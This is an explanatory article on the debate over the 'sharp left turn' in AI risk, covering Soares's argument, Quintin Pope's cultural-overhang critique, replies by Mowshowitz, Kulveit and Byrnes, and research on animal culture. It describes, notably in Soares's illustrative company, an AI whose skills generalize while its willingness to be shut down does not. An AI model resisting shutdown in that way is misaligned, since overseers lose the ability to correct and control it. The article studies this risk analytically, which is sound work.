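# Replies to Quintin Pope's critique of the sharp left turn

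## What Pope argued, and what the replies had to answer

The "sharp left turn" is a scenario from the study of AI risk in which an AI's general abilities rise suddenly in many fields at once, and the methods that had kept it aligned (doing what its developers intended) stop working as this happens. A very rapid rise in abilities alone is just a fast takeoff, which may or may not go badly. The *Sharp Left Turn* topic page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted most of the debate, has much the same definition.

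The idea of a sharp left turn comes from Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In *A central AI alignment problem*, published in June 2022, Soares predicted that some team would eventually build an AI able to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically for its most skilled feats. He also predicted that its alignment would turn out to be shallow at that moment.

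Soares's central comparison is with humans, whose abilities generalized while their attachment to inclusive genetic fitness did not. Natural selection favours this kind of fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. Our ape ancestors could not reason about fitness, but they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and these drives served fitness well enough. Humans can reason about it, yet they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. They went on enjoying their food and invented condoms, even as they built machines that fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry more cargo.

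To illustrate this in AI, Soares imagines a company whose systems pursue goals stated in plain English, let operators shut them down, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the sharp left turn comes, and the systems' skills carry over to new situations but their willingness to be shut down does not.

Soares expects a system's capabilities to generalize further than its alignment because accurate and useful thinking looks much the same whatever one wants, so many kinds of training push a system towards it. He calls this an "attractor well", and argues that nothing pulls a system's goals towards its developers' goals with comparable force. His argument does not strictly depend on human history, though he relies on humans as the one real example we have. It also does not require an AI that rewrites itself, since, as he points out, humans surpassed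 other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

Soares mentioned an obvious reply, that humans surpassed other animals simply because they invented culture, but he declined to argue the point. Ten months later, the AI researcher Quintin Pope based an essay on that reply.

### Where the human jump came from

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares two learning processes, an outer optimizer and the inner optimizer it produces. The outer optimizer is natural selection for brains and, for neural networks, gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to reduce its errors. Pope uses "inner optimizer" to mean the brain's basic learning machinery, not the goals or intelligence that a person ends up with. People who argue from evolution fear that gradient descent will likewise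 produce an inner process that gains abilities far faster than gradient descent could instill them.

Pope's answer begins with animals. They learn throughout their lives, but what they learn dies with them. Pope states without qualification that animals pass only their genes to the next generation, in proportions that selection has shifted slightly.

Humans live through the same cycle with one difference. Cultural transmission, the passing on of learned knowledge by teaching, imitation, speech or writing, saves some fraction of what each generation learned. Children then start from better material than their parents had. The fraction can be very small and still matter, because learning within a lifetime is so much faster than selection. Pope's arithmetic runs as follows:

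- Twenty years is about 630 million seconds. At two updates per second, a brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in a generation.
- Selection takes one step in the same time.
- If one part in 10,000 of the learning survives, that leaves 1.2 billion ÷ 10,000, or about 120,000 updates for each step of selection. Pope rounds this to 100,000.

Two updates per second is meant as a low guess, and the one part in 10,000 is an assumption. The calculation also counts one update in one brain as equal to one step of selection across a whole species, which is crude, although Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figures, because culture would match selection even if only one part in 1.2 billion survived.

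The low break-even point makes the argument robust, but it also implies that even a little teaching or imitation among other animals should have outpaced their genetic evolution. The argument therefore assumes that these animals pass on almost nothing that accumulates, which critics would later challenge.

In Pope's account, our ancestors' individual abilities rose smoothly as their brains grew or became more efficient. For a long time this made little difference, because each generation started over. The result was an overhang, a large unused resource that would suddenly speed up progress once something made it usable. Culture was the "kludgy workaround" that did so. Pope argues that people predicting AI should look at how a single brain's abilities respond to more scale or better algorithms, and that this response is continuous.

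### Why Pope finds no such overhang in AI training

To copy evolution, a developer would have to divide the available computing power among millions of tiny models, train each one for billions of steps, note which designs did slightly better, and then delete all the models. Nobody does this, because it is a very inefficient use of computing power. Developers put their computing power into one big model, guided by scaling laws, which are measured relationships between performance and model size, data and computing power. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so it didn't need extensive tuning at full size. In this sense, Pope writes, "we've already figured out and applied the sharp left turn".

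Pope himself raises the objection that developers train each new model from scratch, which looks somewhat like a generation dying. But each leading model also uses several times the computing power of the one before. If the multiple is ten, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one ninth, of what the new model uses. Reusing all of that past work would be a gain of about 11%. With a smaller multiple the gain would be larger, but nowhere near the factor of billions that Pope finds in human evolution.

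Pope also points to experiments in which researchers put one learning process inside another. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method for training networks to pick up new tasks quickly, used 10 to 40 times more computing power on the inner process than on the outer. A later paper reported about the same performance with almost all, or even all, of the inner process removed. Two papers are weak evidence about all future training methods, but they fit the claim that giving the inner process far more computing power than the outer improves performance little.

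One of Pope's supporting guesses looks less likely today. He doubted that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion covered basic research, synthetic data and scaling experiments, so it is not an estimate of spending on tuning, and GPT-4 was an earlier model. Even so, research and experiments take a much larger share of computing than Pope's guess suggests. This weakens his main argument only slightly, because a company that could turn all of that spending into final training would increase the computing used there only tenfold.

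### The inference, and the car maker run by clowns

From this Pope draws a conclusion that he marks as extremely important. It is a conditional with two premises:

- IF we understand the mechanism behind the human jump,
- AND that mechanism does not apply to AI development,
- THEN there is no reason to refer to evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop.

Pope means the last line strictly. He rules out evolution both as evidence for a sharp left turn and as an illustration of some wider tendency that might produce one ("not for anything"). A critic can therefore deny either premise, or accept both and deny that they support a conclusion this broad.

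Pope illustrates the point with a story about engineers trying to build very reliable cars. Someone warns them that their prototypes will burst into flames once they carry heavy enough loads, though none has ever done so. The evidence for the warning is that cars from an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded. The engineers investigate and discover that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Pope says other car makers can learn almost nothing from this, because there is no general factor of "explodeyness" that affects everyone who builds cars.

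Pope adds that a bad comparison can mislead even where the danger is real. Ordinary car makers do have to worry about fire, because fuel tanks can ignite in a crash. But if they relied on EVO-Inc.'s crash data, they would put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not protect the fuel tank.

The story illustrates the conditional but does not support the first premise, because the engineers in it simply find the landmines. Whether anyone has found the equivalent for human evolution is a question about prehistory.

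What would the landmines be in AI? Pope lists three things a developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons that humans had one:

1. Deliberately create an inner optimizer whose own training objective makes no mention of human values. (The brain learns from prediction errors and reward signals, and neither refers to genetic fitness.)
2. Give that inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer one.
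3. Let it run with no supervision or intervention from the outer optimizer. (Evolution does not step in when a person is failing to learn fitness-promoting behaviour.)

Pope thinks no sane developer would do this, even one who cared only about performance. The list covers only what it would take to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, not every way an AI could become misaligned.

Soares's condom example suggests a failure under distribution shift, a change between the situations a system was trained in and those it later meets. Selection trained humans in the ancestral environment, but in the modern one they use condoms, which works against genetic fitness. Pope rejects this description because people keep learning all their lives. Pope sees ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same kind of system on different data, rather than one trained system moved to a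 new setting, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently. Pope concludes that the gap between human values and genetic fitness is no evidence about how far an AI's values will drift between training and use.

### Fast takeoff by other routes

None of this rules out a fast takeoff, and Pope accepts two ways one could happen. AIs could contribute to AI research, creating a feedback loop in which progress speeds up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. Or AIs could seek out or refine their own training data. An AI trying to get better at bioengineering, for instance, might gather and analyse new biological data much faster than human scientists do.

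Pope thinks it matters a great deal whether evolution is a good guide to a fast takeoff, even if one is possible anyway, and he names four differences.

- The takeoff would be less abrupt. Both routes resemble culture a little, in that the output of one generation feeds the training of the next, but neither would suddenly release an optimizer several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.
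- It would be easier to navigate. Early forms of both processes already exist, so researchers can test the alignment risks on current systems.
- The gains would be less general. Humans became good at so many things by widening their stock of knowledge over many generations, largely through science, and not through some small change to the brain. On this view an AI should not become suddenly general unless its training data widens to match.
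- Alignment techniques would mostly carry over, though Pope regards the route through training data as the riskier of the two.

Pope's claims about abruptness and generality depend partly on his account of human history. His claims that developers can manage capability gains through testing and that alignment will carry over are forecasts about AI, and showing that evolution is a poor guide does not help establish them.

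The essay appeared on 11 April 2023 and drew dozens of comments. On 29 September, Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named it one of two first-prize winners, worth $50,000, from 135 entries. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that has since changed its name, had asked for new considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft explained that the judges liked some of the winning entries for their crisp arguments, though they did not share the conclusions.

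The prize prompted the two replies that matter most here, both from people who thought the essay now had more influence than it deserved. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, published *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) on 5 October, and Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, followed on 9 October. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, had already objected in the comments under the essay, and he returned to the subject with a long review on 28 January 2025.

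## Can the human case count as evidence at all?

Mowshowitz did not accept every step of Pope's argument, but he thought that even if every step were sound, the conclusion would fail because human history would still provide some evidence. Pope answered with a comment longer than the post, and Mowshowitz worked through it in several comments. Much of their exchange is about inference in general, and about when one case is evidence about another.

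### Arguing from past cases

Forecasters often reason from a reference class, a set of past cases they think resemble the one they want to predict. Mowshowitz objected that Pope's rule for when to stop citing evolution would exclude most reference-class arguments, because we often know why a past case turned out as it did, and the same mechanism seldom applies directly to the new one. He said he had not seen Pope or other sceptics use such a strict rule elsewhere.

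Pope replied that the rule is ordinary, because in most pairs of facts, neither is evidence about the other. We can't learn anything about North Korea's nuclear weapons programme from the pattern of dust on his pillow, for example. Mowshowitz agreed about the dust, but he did not think evolution and AI were unrelated in this way. He argued that even when one thing is evidence about another, the two usually differ in important ways, and that these differences weaken the inference without invalidating it.

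Mowshowitz has the better of this part of the exchange, but Pope had a more careful argument. Pope accepts that evolution and AI development share some causes, if only the laws of physics. He proposes a procedure for working out what follows from them:

1. Build a causal model of human evolution and another of AI development.
2. Use what happened to humans to revise the factors in the evolution model.
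3. Carry the revised values over to any factor that also appears in the AI model.
4. See whether the AI model now predicts anything different.

The human case often will not count as evidence about AI, because the same factor can have very different effects in our models of human evolution and AI development. For example, suppose that a stronger optimizer running for more steps makes more progress. In AI development, this principle means that scaling laws will continue. In human evolution, it predicts an extremely sharp jump, because culture suddenly made about nine orders of magnitude more optimization power usable. Seeing that jump therefore gives us no reason to change our view of the principle or of AI.

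Pope's other example is the hypothesis that agents trained by reward just do what they are trained to do, "without any weirdness". He thinks this is false, but closer to the truth than most people on LessWrong believe. It would be fairly good news for AI. It also predicts that modern humans will behave very differently from their ancestors, since each generation learns from different data. Mowshowitz replied that he more or less believes the hypothesis, given how he understands "weirdness", but does not find it reassuring. He thinks a system that gains the ability to do something its developers would hate may well do it, and he would not call that weird.

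This reply shows the limit of Pope's procedure. If a harmless model of AI development and a dangerous one both fit the human record, we cannot use the record to decide which is right, so Pope needs other evidence for the harmless one.

When Pope runs the procedure himself, he gets four lessons that he calls trivial or obvious:

- More optimization power leads to faster progress.
- Human-level general intelligence is possible.
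- Searching over network designs is a bad way to spend most of one's computing power.
- Retraining the same design from scratch on different data leads to different behaviour.

These are still lessons from evolution, which seems to conflict with the essay's "not for anything". Pope explained that he had meant to rule out using the human jump as evidence for a sharp left turn in AI, and keeping evolution as an informative analogy for some other aspect of AI development. Mowshowitz accepted that he had read the claim more strongly than Pope intended, though he could not see how else to read it. He also thought it hardly mattered whether people cite evolution or the models that explain it, as long as they can agree on the models.

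### Does the clown company teach anything?

Pope invented a car maker, EVO-Inc., to show that two cases can look alike without either being evidence about the other. Mowshowitz disagreed, even about the imaginary company. He argued that if we learned a major company had been using landmines as hubcaps, and had still dominated the market and built the world's most functional cars until recently, that would be valuable information about whether to trust corporations, or people in general, to notice obvious dangers.

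Pope answered that this assumes the clowns' dangerous cars and anyone else's have a common cause. His essay had tried to rule this out by saying that EVO-Inc.'s managers were neither greedy executives cutting corners nor naive optimists. Mowshowitz thought the example still supported his own argument, because even an absurd story written to have no shared causes turned out to contain some.

Both points can be true. EVO-Inc.'s success would teach us something about car buyers and regulators, who are the same for every car maker, but it would not make a fire in another company's car more likely. The story doesn't show whether evolution and AI development share something like that market, which is the question that matters for AI.

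Pope says that people who hear his argument in person often try to save the analogy by having evolution stand for the programmers rather than for gradient descent. He rejects this version too, because programmers' reasons for choosing a training method are nothing like the causes that led evolution to produce brains.

### How close must the match be?

Mowshowitz thought that Pope's three conditions for repeating the human jump (a deliberately created inner optimizer, billions of times stronger than the outer one, with no supervision) matched the human case more closely than necessary. In his view, it matters whether an inner optimizer exists, not whether anyone intended it. He suggested that GPT-4 may already simulate something of the kind when it predicts people who are pursuing goals, and he questioned whether anyone had created that deliberately. He also saw no need for a factor of billions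 if the inner optimizer is better at the things that matter.

Mowshowitz argued that supervision can fail just by being too weak, and he used the human case as evidence. In his account, reproductive fitness has always constrained culture. For example, monastic communities limited their own size. But the constraint worked better when culture changed slowly. Far more people now live in cultures that do badly by the standard of fitness, even though selection never stopped acting on them.

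Pope called this a misreading, because his list covered only sharp left turns with the same causes as the human one, not every way one could happen. Mowshowitz admitted he had not had this distinction fully in mind. He still could not see why the parallel needed the extra conditions, especially "deliberately", since evolution does nothing deliberately.

The factor of billions is easier to defend than the deliberateness. On Pope's account, the factor measures the overhang that culture released, so a much smaller factor would have produced a much smaller jump. Deliberateness plays no part in that mechanism. It seems to reflect Pope's belief that nobody could miss such an optimizer, since a footnote in his essay advises worried developers to look for a part of the system that updates about a billion times more often than the outer optimizer. That is a reason to doubt that developers would create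 one by accident, but it doesn't show that weaker advantages and imperfect supervision are safe.

### Parallels with the human brain

Mowshowitz also accused Pope of a double standard. In his experience, Pope often cites parallels between humans and AIs as grounds for optimism when he could just as easily list differences.

Pope answered that the degree of likeness is the wrong test. A brain and a neural network obviously differ, but they share components that play similar roles in how each one learns. Evolution works on two levels, with selection shaping a learner that then does its own learning, and this prevents most such transfers. Pope gave two examples of what brains can teach us:

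- Brains learn without gradient descent, so some other learning rule must be competitive with it, at least on brain-like designs.
- Brains need far less data than GPT-4 did, so some designs must learn far more from the same amount of data.

These inferences are sound, but they do not answer Mowshowitz's complaint, which was about parallels used to predict good outcomes. Both inferences are about capabilities, and both are existence proofs, which need only one working example and hardly any likeness. To defend the parallels Mowshowitz objected to, Pope would have to show that whatever makes people care about one another has a counterpart in AI training, and that it has the same effect there. His distinction between likeness and causal structure leaves room for such an argument but does not supply it.

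### The history that did not happen

Mowshowitz's most direct argument against "no evidence" imagines a history in which civilization took millions of years of slow, steady gains to reach its present state, and people consciously devoted themselves mostly to their genetic fitness. Mowshowitz says it would be crazy not to change our expectations about AI in that world. So the history we actually had must count as evidence too.

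The logic is valid because if failing to see something would lower our confidence in a hypothesis, seeing it must raise our confidence at least a little. It doesn't settle how much our confidence should rise, which Pope addressed in terms of probability.

Let G be the hypothesis that general features of optimization cause sharp left turns in many settings, including AI. Pope reads Soares as saying that the human jump was nearly certain if G is true and nearly impossible if it is false, which would make the jump very strong evidence for G. But Pope holds that the jump was nearly certain even if G is false, because of the overhang that culture released.

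Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives G a probability of 0.30 before considering human history, and that G makes the jump certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability of G after seeing the jump is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × *q*), where *q* is the chance of a jump if G is false.

| Chance of the jump if G is false (*q*) | Probability of G after seeing the jump |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
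| 0.99 | 0.302 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

With *q* at 0.99, the jump is almost no evidence for G. Its absence would have refuted G, because G made the jump certain, but a history without a jump had a probability of only 0.70 × 0.01, or 0.7%. The remaining probability, over 99%, was of a rise in confidence too small to notice. Mowshowitz's imaginary history can therefore be as striking as he says, even though the real one barely changes how likely G is.

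The bottom row leaves G at 0.30, where it started, so it does not refute G either. Someone who believed in sharp left turns because of the human example would have to give up that reason, but this would not affect Soares's argument that many kinds of training push a system towards accurate thinking.

Pope called Mowshowitz's slow history close to impossible, and said it would contradict nearly all of his own models of how optimizing processes gain capabilities. Mowshowitz did not find it so strange. He could imagine a novel about a culture that honours people for maximizing their genetic fitness, which might even help explain why its civilization developed so slowly. But being able to imagine such a history does not make it likely, and *q* depends on how likely it was.

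### Two facts in one

The imaginary history changes both the pace of progress and what people want. Pope attributes the pace to culture, and the change in wants to each generation being a fresh training run on new data. Either explanation could be right even if the other is wrong.

Mowshowitz found the second one far from comforting. He argued that if what a person ends up wanting depends so heavily on the details of training, developers have plenty to worry about, because they keep training more capable systems in new ways on new data. Pope was baffled by this and asked where else a system's alignment could come from. He said developers affect it through the data and training conditions they choose. Mowshowitz later accepted that they had meant different things by "inner optimizer", but was no more reassured. Pope had explained how developers could get alignment right, but Mowshowitz was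 asking how likely they are to do so.

Even people who count the human case as evidence disagree about which side it supports, and some dispute whether human wants are a failure of alignment at all. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judges the result by evolution's own measure and finds that human intelligence increased fitness enormously. He argues that if intelligent species commonly turned against fitness, we should find ruined cities left by other species, such as dinosaurs or elephants, that became intelligent and stopped reproducing. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because we would also expect none if no other species had ever become that intelligent. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that if the analogy with evolution holds, AIs should be much more likely to do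 what they were selected for.

### How certain was the jump?

Mowshowitz's most important concession is that there is no reason to cite the human jump as evidence if it was sufficiently overdetermined, meaning that it was bound to happen one way or another. In that case, he agrees, people should discuss whatever made it inevitable. But he thinks the example is worth raising because most people would not have found those mechanisms obvious before they knew the outcome.

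He also grants that the jump was somewhat overdetermined. He expects that if our ancestors had kept growing more intelligent without making this particular jump, they would have made a somewhat different one later. This helps Pope less than it might seem to, because although a jump made inevitable by one peculiar bottleneck would tell us little about AI, a jump that several unrelated routes all led to begins to look like the general tendency Pope denies.

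Mowshowitz also sees many smaller sharp left turns in human life, whenever people get new abilities and are far from the situations they learned in. He admits this stretches the term. A list of such cases, each with a sudden gain in general ability and a breakdown of earlier restraints, would be much better evidence than a single jump, but he gave no such list in his reply to Pope.

How strongly the jump supports G depends on how confident we are in Pope's account. Suppose someone starts with the same invented probability of 0.30 for G and is 70% sure that Pope is right and the jump was certain even without G. If they assume that the chance of a jump without G is 0.1 if he is wrong, the overall chance of a jump without G is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.73, and seeing the jump raises the probability of G from 0.30 to 0.37. At 95% confidence in Pope's account, it would rise only to 0.31. Confidence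 that high would have to come from the record of how human culture began.

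## What made human culture take off?

Pope's conclusion about AI depends on knowing why human abilities jumped. In his account, humans, unlike other animals, began to pass on what they had learned. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit (2023) places this reading of evolutionary history somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong". Byrnes accepts more of it but thinks it omits most of what makes culture powerful.

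### Do other animals start from nothing?

Kulveit argues that getting some of what their parents learned is so useful to young animals that ways of passing it on have evolved many times. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. Mothers pass on microbes and hormones, and a beaver's dam shapes the lives of beavers born long after its builder died. Since so many species have a way around the genetic bottleneck, Kulveit finds it surprising that no species before humans made the enormous gain available from passing on more.

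Pope answered that these channels are roughly saturated. Each gives every generation the same head start over what its genes alone would provide. Human culture carries more from one generation to the next, so human abilities keep growing. Kulveit doubted that the animal channels are saturated. He thought it more likely that animals could pass on more but would gain too little for it to be worthwhile.

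Kulveit also posted his reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter thought his examples were far weaker than speech. The commenter argued that epigenetic inheritance only adjusts how strongly genes are expressed, and that a dam changes the surroundings but doesn't show others how to build one. The commenter suggested changing Pope's claim slightly, to say that animals may pass on some learning but do not improve on it step by step.

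Research on animals supports the repaired claim better than the original. Howard-Spink, Tennie and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials*, used 22,547 hours of observations of wild orangutans to simulate how young ones learn what to eat. An adult eats about 250 foods. The simulated orangutans visited an average of 27 feeding patches a day until the age of 15, so they had many thousands of chances to learn alone, but they reliably reached an adult-sized diet only if they could learn from others in several ways, such as feeding close to them and watching them eat. Orangutans therefore seem to pass on a good deal of knowledge as well as genes, though the simulation did not test whether that knowledge improves over the generations.

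Culture may also build up over generations in a few other species. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep moved to areas where earlier herds had been wiped out. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades and generations they travelled further and got better at reaching fresh grazing at high altitude. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* challenges the belief that only humans can learn from others what they could never have worked out alone.

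Such cases are still disputed. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* notes that few animal examples meet all four core criteria for cumulative culture: new variants arise, others learn them socially, performance improves, and the process repeats. Even when a behaviour seems to meet all four, animals may be reinventing it after seeing what others achieve.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance and the effects parents have on their young. They concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, and that human culture differs in being open-ended, with no apparent limit to the variety it can produce. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan explains that epigenetic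 and parental effects also accumulate in other species, but the accumulation then stops.

This is close to Pope's picture of saturated channels, in which animal culture hits a ceiling. But Morgan suspects the ceiling comes from how animals think rather than from the channel. They may find it hard to imagine long sequences of actions, or goals within goals, like those involved in making breakfast. If so, a better channel would not help them much, because they would have little more to send through it.

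Pope has some evidence that social learning is special in humans. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* describes tests that a team led by the psychologist Michael Tomasello gave to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did better only in social learning. Kulveit had already objected to this kind of inference, because some ten thousand generations of living with culture have changed human genes. Today's children may be good at absorbing culture because their ancestors already had it. He points out that Chihuahuas also differ greatly from wolves, but not because wolves had an overhang of loyalty and harmlessness.

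The first steps towards culture may have brought little benefit, which could also explain what surprised Kulveit. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an earlier forum post, cites work suggesting that the usefulness of culture rises exponentially with the accuracy of copying. A skill that learners copy correctly 90% of the time survives about ten copies on average, while at 95% it survives about twenty. Species with poor copying would then gain little from a small improvement, and might not reach the large gains for a very long time. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a study by Denton and colleagues that likewise suggests several barriers, which would explain why extensive cumulative culture is so rare.

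### How much can mirror neurons carry?

Kulveit's main example of a channel with plenty of capacity is mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex behave this way. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys can copy their parents' behaviour in great detail, so a lack of capacity cannot be holding them back.

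The 10% figure doesn't support that much. It counts cells that respond to a familiar kind of movement and doesn't measure how much a monkey learns by watching. The human evidence is mixed. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* reports that people imitate less well when researchers use magnetic pulses to suppress one of the brain areas with mirror properties. But *Are there dedicated neural mechanisms for imitation?* found no sign that mirror areas play a specific role when people carry out responses they learned earlier by watching someone else. Mirror neurons may well contribute to imitation, but neither finding shows that they provide the high-capacity channel Kulveit describes.

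The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected instead that mirror neurons convey how to do something but not why it works. This matters less than it seems to, because people can improve a solution without understanding it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews experiments in which people passed solutions along a chain, each person learning from the one before. The solutions could improve even when nobody knew why they worked, as long as people copied the successful ones. Teaching and language helped, but even crude imitation can support some progress if people choose well what to copy.

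### A second evolutionary search

Kulveit suggests that culture began as a second evolutionary search. Ideas vary, people copy some more than others, and the copies vary in turn, so ideas can evolve as genes do, but faster. The search takes off once the average idea produces more than one new copy before it disappears. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infections and write it as *R* > 1.

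A small change around this threshold has large effects. Suppose 100 people hold an idea, and each round of copying replaces every holder with 0.9 new ones on average. After fifty rounds the idea has very probably died out. If the average is 1.1, about 11,700 people hold it. (These numbers are only an illustration, and they assume the population is large enough.)

On this view, humans gained so much because the search found things like fire, symbolic communication, and groups whose members specialize and trade. People needed some way to pass these discoveries on, but Kulveit thinks the channels our ancestors already had may have been enough to get culture started.

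He illustrates the difference with an imaginary case. Suppose there is a string of 128 bits, about as much information as sixteen characters of plain text, and any human ancestor who repeats it exactly can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. Our ancestors can easily remember and transmit that much, but nobody knows the string. Being able to transmit more would not help them. Getting 127 of the bits right would not help either, so they cannot reach the string through gradual improvement.

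Then someone discovers the whole string. If people learn it only from their parents, and those who know it leave 1.5 times as many descendants as those who don't, the ratio of knowers to non-knowers grows by half each generation. Starting from one person in 10,000, half the population knows the spell after 23 generations, or less than 500 years. People's abilities have jumped even though their capacity to transmit knowledge never changed.

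If the spell is taken literally, our ancestors would never have found it, because they could only guess among about 3 × 10³⁸ strings of that length. A real equivalent would have to be much shorter, have many working versions, or be reachable through useful intermediate steps. Such steps would also make the jump less sudden. Kulveit's example still shows that a jump need not come from a sudden increase in transmission.

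Language is the obvious candidate for what made human culture take off. Jacob Cannell objected in the comments that without symbolic language, none of Kulveit's channels could carry much general knowledge about the world. He thought civilization began when people passed on more new knowledge than was lost through deaths. Kulveit thought this objection helped his own case, though it seems to support Pope. He compared language to a modem, which lets an old telephone line carry far more data over the same wire. Language is more like new software than a bigger channel, and new software can arrive suddenly.

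Pope's later position leaves room for this. He wrote that an overhang was necessary for the human jump but not sufficient, and that many other factors doubtless mattered. Kulveit complained that this made the theory harder to refute and its implications for AI less clear. He asked whether the energy stored in wood counted as an overhang before people discovered fire. The complaint is fair, because if any unused resource counts, Pope has to show not only that AI developers already make good use of what their models learn, but also that there is no other large resource for an AI to find.

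### When was the jump?

Another commenter under Kulveit's post doubted that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* was a sharp left turn. The commenter said our species appeared about 300,000 years ago with only a moderate advantage over its relatives. It spread out of Africa about 55,000 years ago, took up farming about 12,000 years ago and began to write about 6,000 years ago. The commenter thought farming was a better candidate for the start of the jump, which became obvious in population figures with the Industrial Revolution.

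This is hard to explain by transmission alone, since people presumably taught and imitated one another for hundreds of thousands of years before they farmed. Pope could reply that accumulation starts slowly and compounds. But farming also fits badly with Kulveit's string. The commenter notes that farming began independently in six places, which would be an odd coincidence if it had depended on one lucky find.

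The commenter's own explanation is that early *Homo sapiens* had large but poorly organized brains, which selection then improved for some 250,000 years without changing the shape of the skull much. This is speculative, but if it is right, Pope is wrong to say that the brain's design changed very little while culture was taking off.

### Choosing among ideas

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals, but objects that this is only part of the first of three ingredients of open-ended progress: generating and sharing ideas, selecting the better ones, and building on those. Pope discusses the sharing of ideas at length but leaves out selection and open-ended accumulation. A group with only the first ingredient could exchange ideas constantly and still end up with nonsense.

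Byrnes distinguishes two ways of selecting ideas. One is to test them against new evidence from outside, as when a bridge holds or a company goes bankrupt. Natural selection works entirely this way, with no understanding of why anything succeeds. The other, which Byrnes calls discernment, is to judge whether an idea is plausible, consistent and fits what one already knows. If you lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics, even though no experiment or computer has checked their work. Their discernment also improves with practice.

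Most research uses both outside evidence and discernment. Byrnes compares the evidence to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Scientists need some idea of what is going on before they can decide which measurement to make or what a result means, and some scientists make far more progress per measurement than others. He therefore calls it "complete nonsense" to gauge how far an AI has gone beyond human knowledge by counting the new data it has collected. He thinks Pope's account of AIs that seek out their own training data implies something like this.

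Byrnes anticipates the cynical reply that human discernment may not be worth much, since moral philosophy, economics and military strategy all lack easy outside tests and have arguably made no real progress in fifty years. Byrnes thinks this reply has some truth to it but is much too strong.

If people can improve a tool by imitating whoever does best with it, as the experiments on copying suggest, then early culture may have relied mostly on outside tests. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it. Either answer is compatible with Byrnes's three ingredients, because he allows selection by outside tests as well as by discernment. But discernment may have mattered much more to science than to the origin of culture.

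His third ingredient has better support. Morgan and Feldman also conclude that open-endedness distinguishes human culture. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, adds that refining existing tools is not enough to produce open-endedness, because people also have to keep finding new natural effects to exploit. For example, a toolmaker can keep improving the shape of a spear without ever discovering metalworking, which depends on what heat does to ore.

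### The story of Ev

Like Pope, Byrnes believes that evolution learns too differently from any likely AI training method for the usual analogy between them to be very useful. He prefers to compare AI training with the learning a person does in one lifetime, and the human genome with the code programmers write. So that he can still use human history, he replaces evolution with a fictional designer.

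Ev is a demigod who creates humans in Africa 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to behave in ways that roughly maximize their inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives that make injuries hurt and sweet food taste good. She tests her design on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it until she is satisfied, and then leaves humans alone until 2025.

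When she returns, the people have basically the same brains, but they want and do things she could never have predicted in detail. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the design of a tattoo. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. People now satisfy the drive to explore that she gave them by staying indoors and exploring video game worlds. Hardly anyone wants genetic fitness for its own sake. If they did, men would bid their life savings to become sperm donors.

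The drives Ev gave her people worked well in the world where she tested them, so she made no obvious mistake. But her people then used their ability to learn to build a different world. Byrnes calls this change a self-generated distribution shift. Soares's argument applies here, because accurate thinking was still useful in the new world but nothing kept what people wanted in line with what Ev wanted.

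The story avoids some of Pope's objections. Ev is a designer who chooses the drives and the learning method, so she resembles an AI developer more than natural selection does. Pope's remark that ancient and modern people are separate training runs on different data doesn't help her much, because earlier people produced the new data. Her surprises also don't depend on a single bottleneck that can be removed only once. Byrnes is confident that she would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years.

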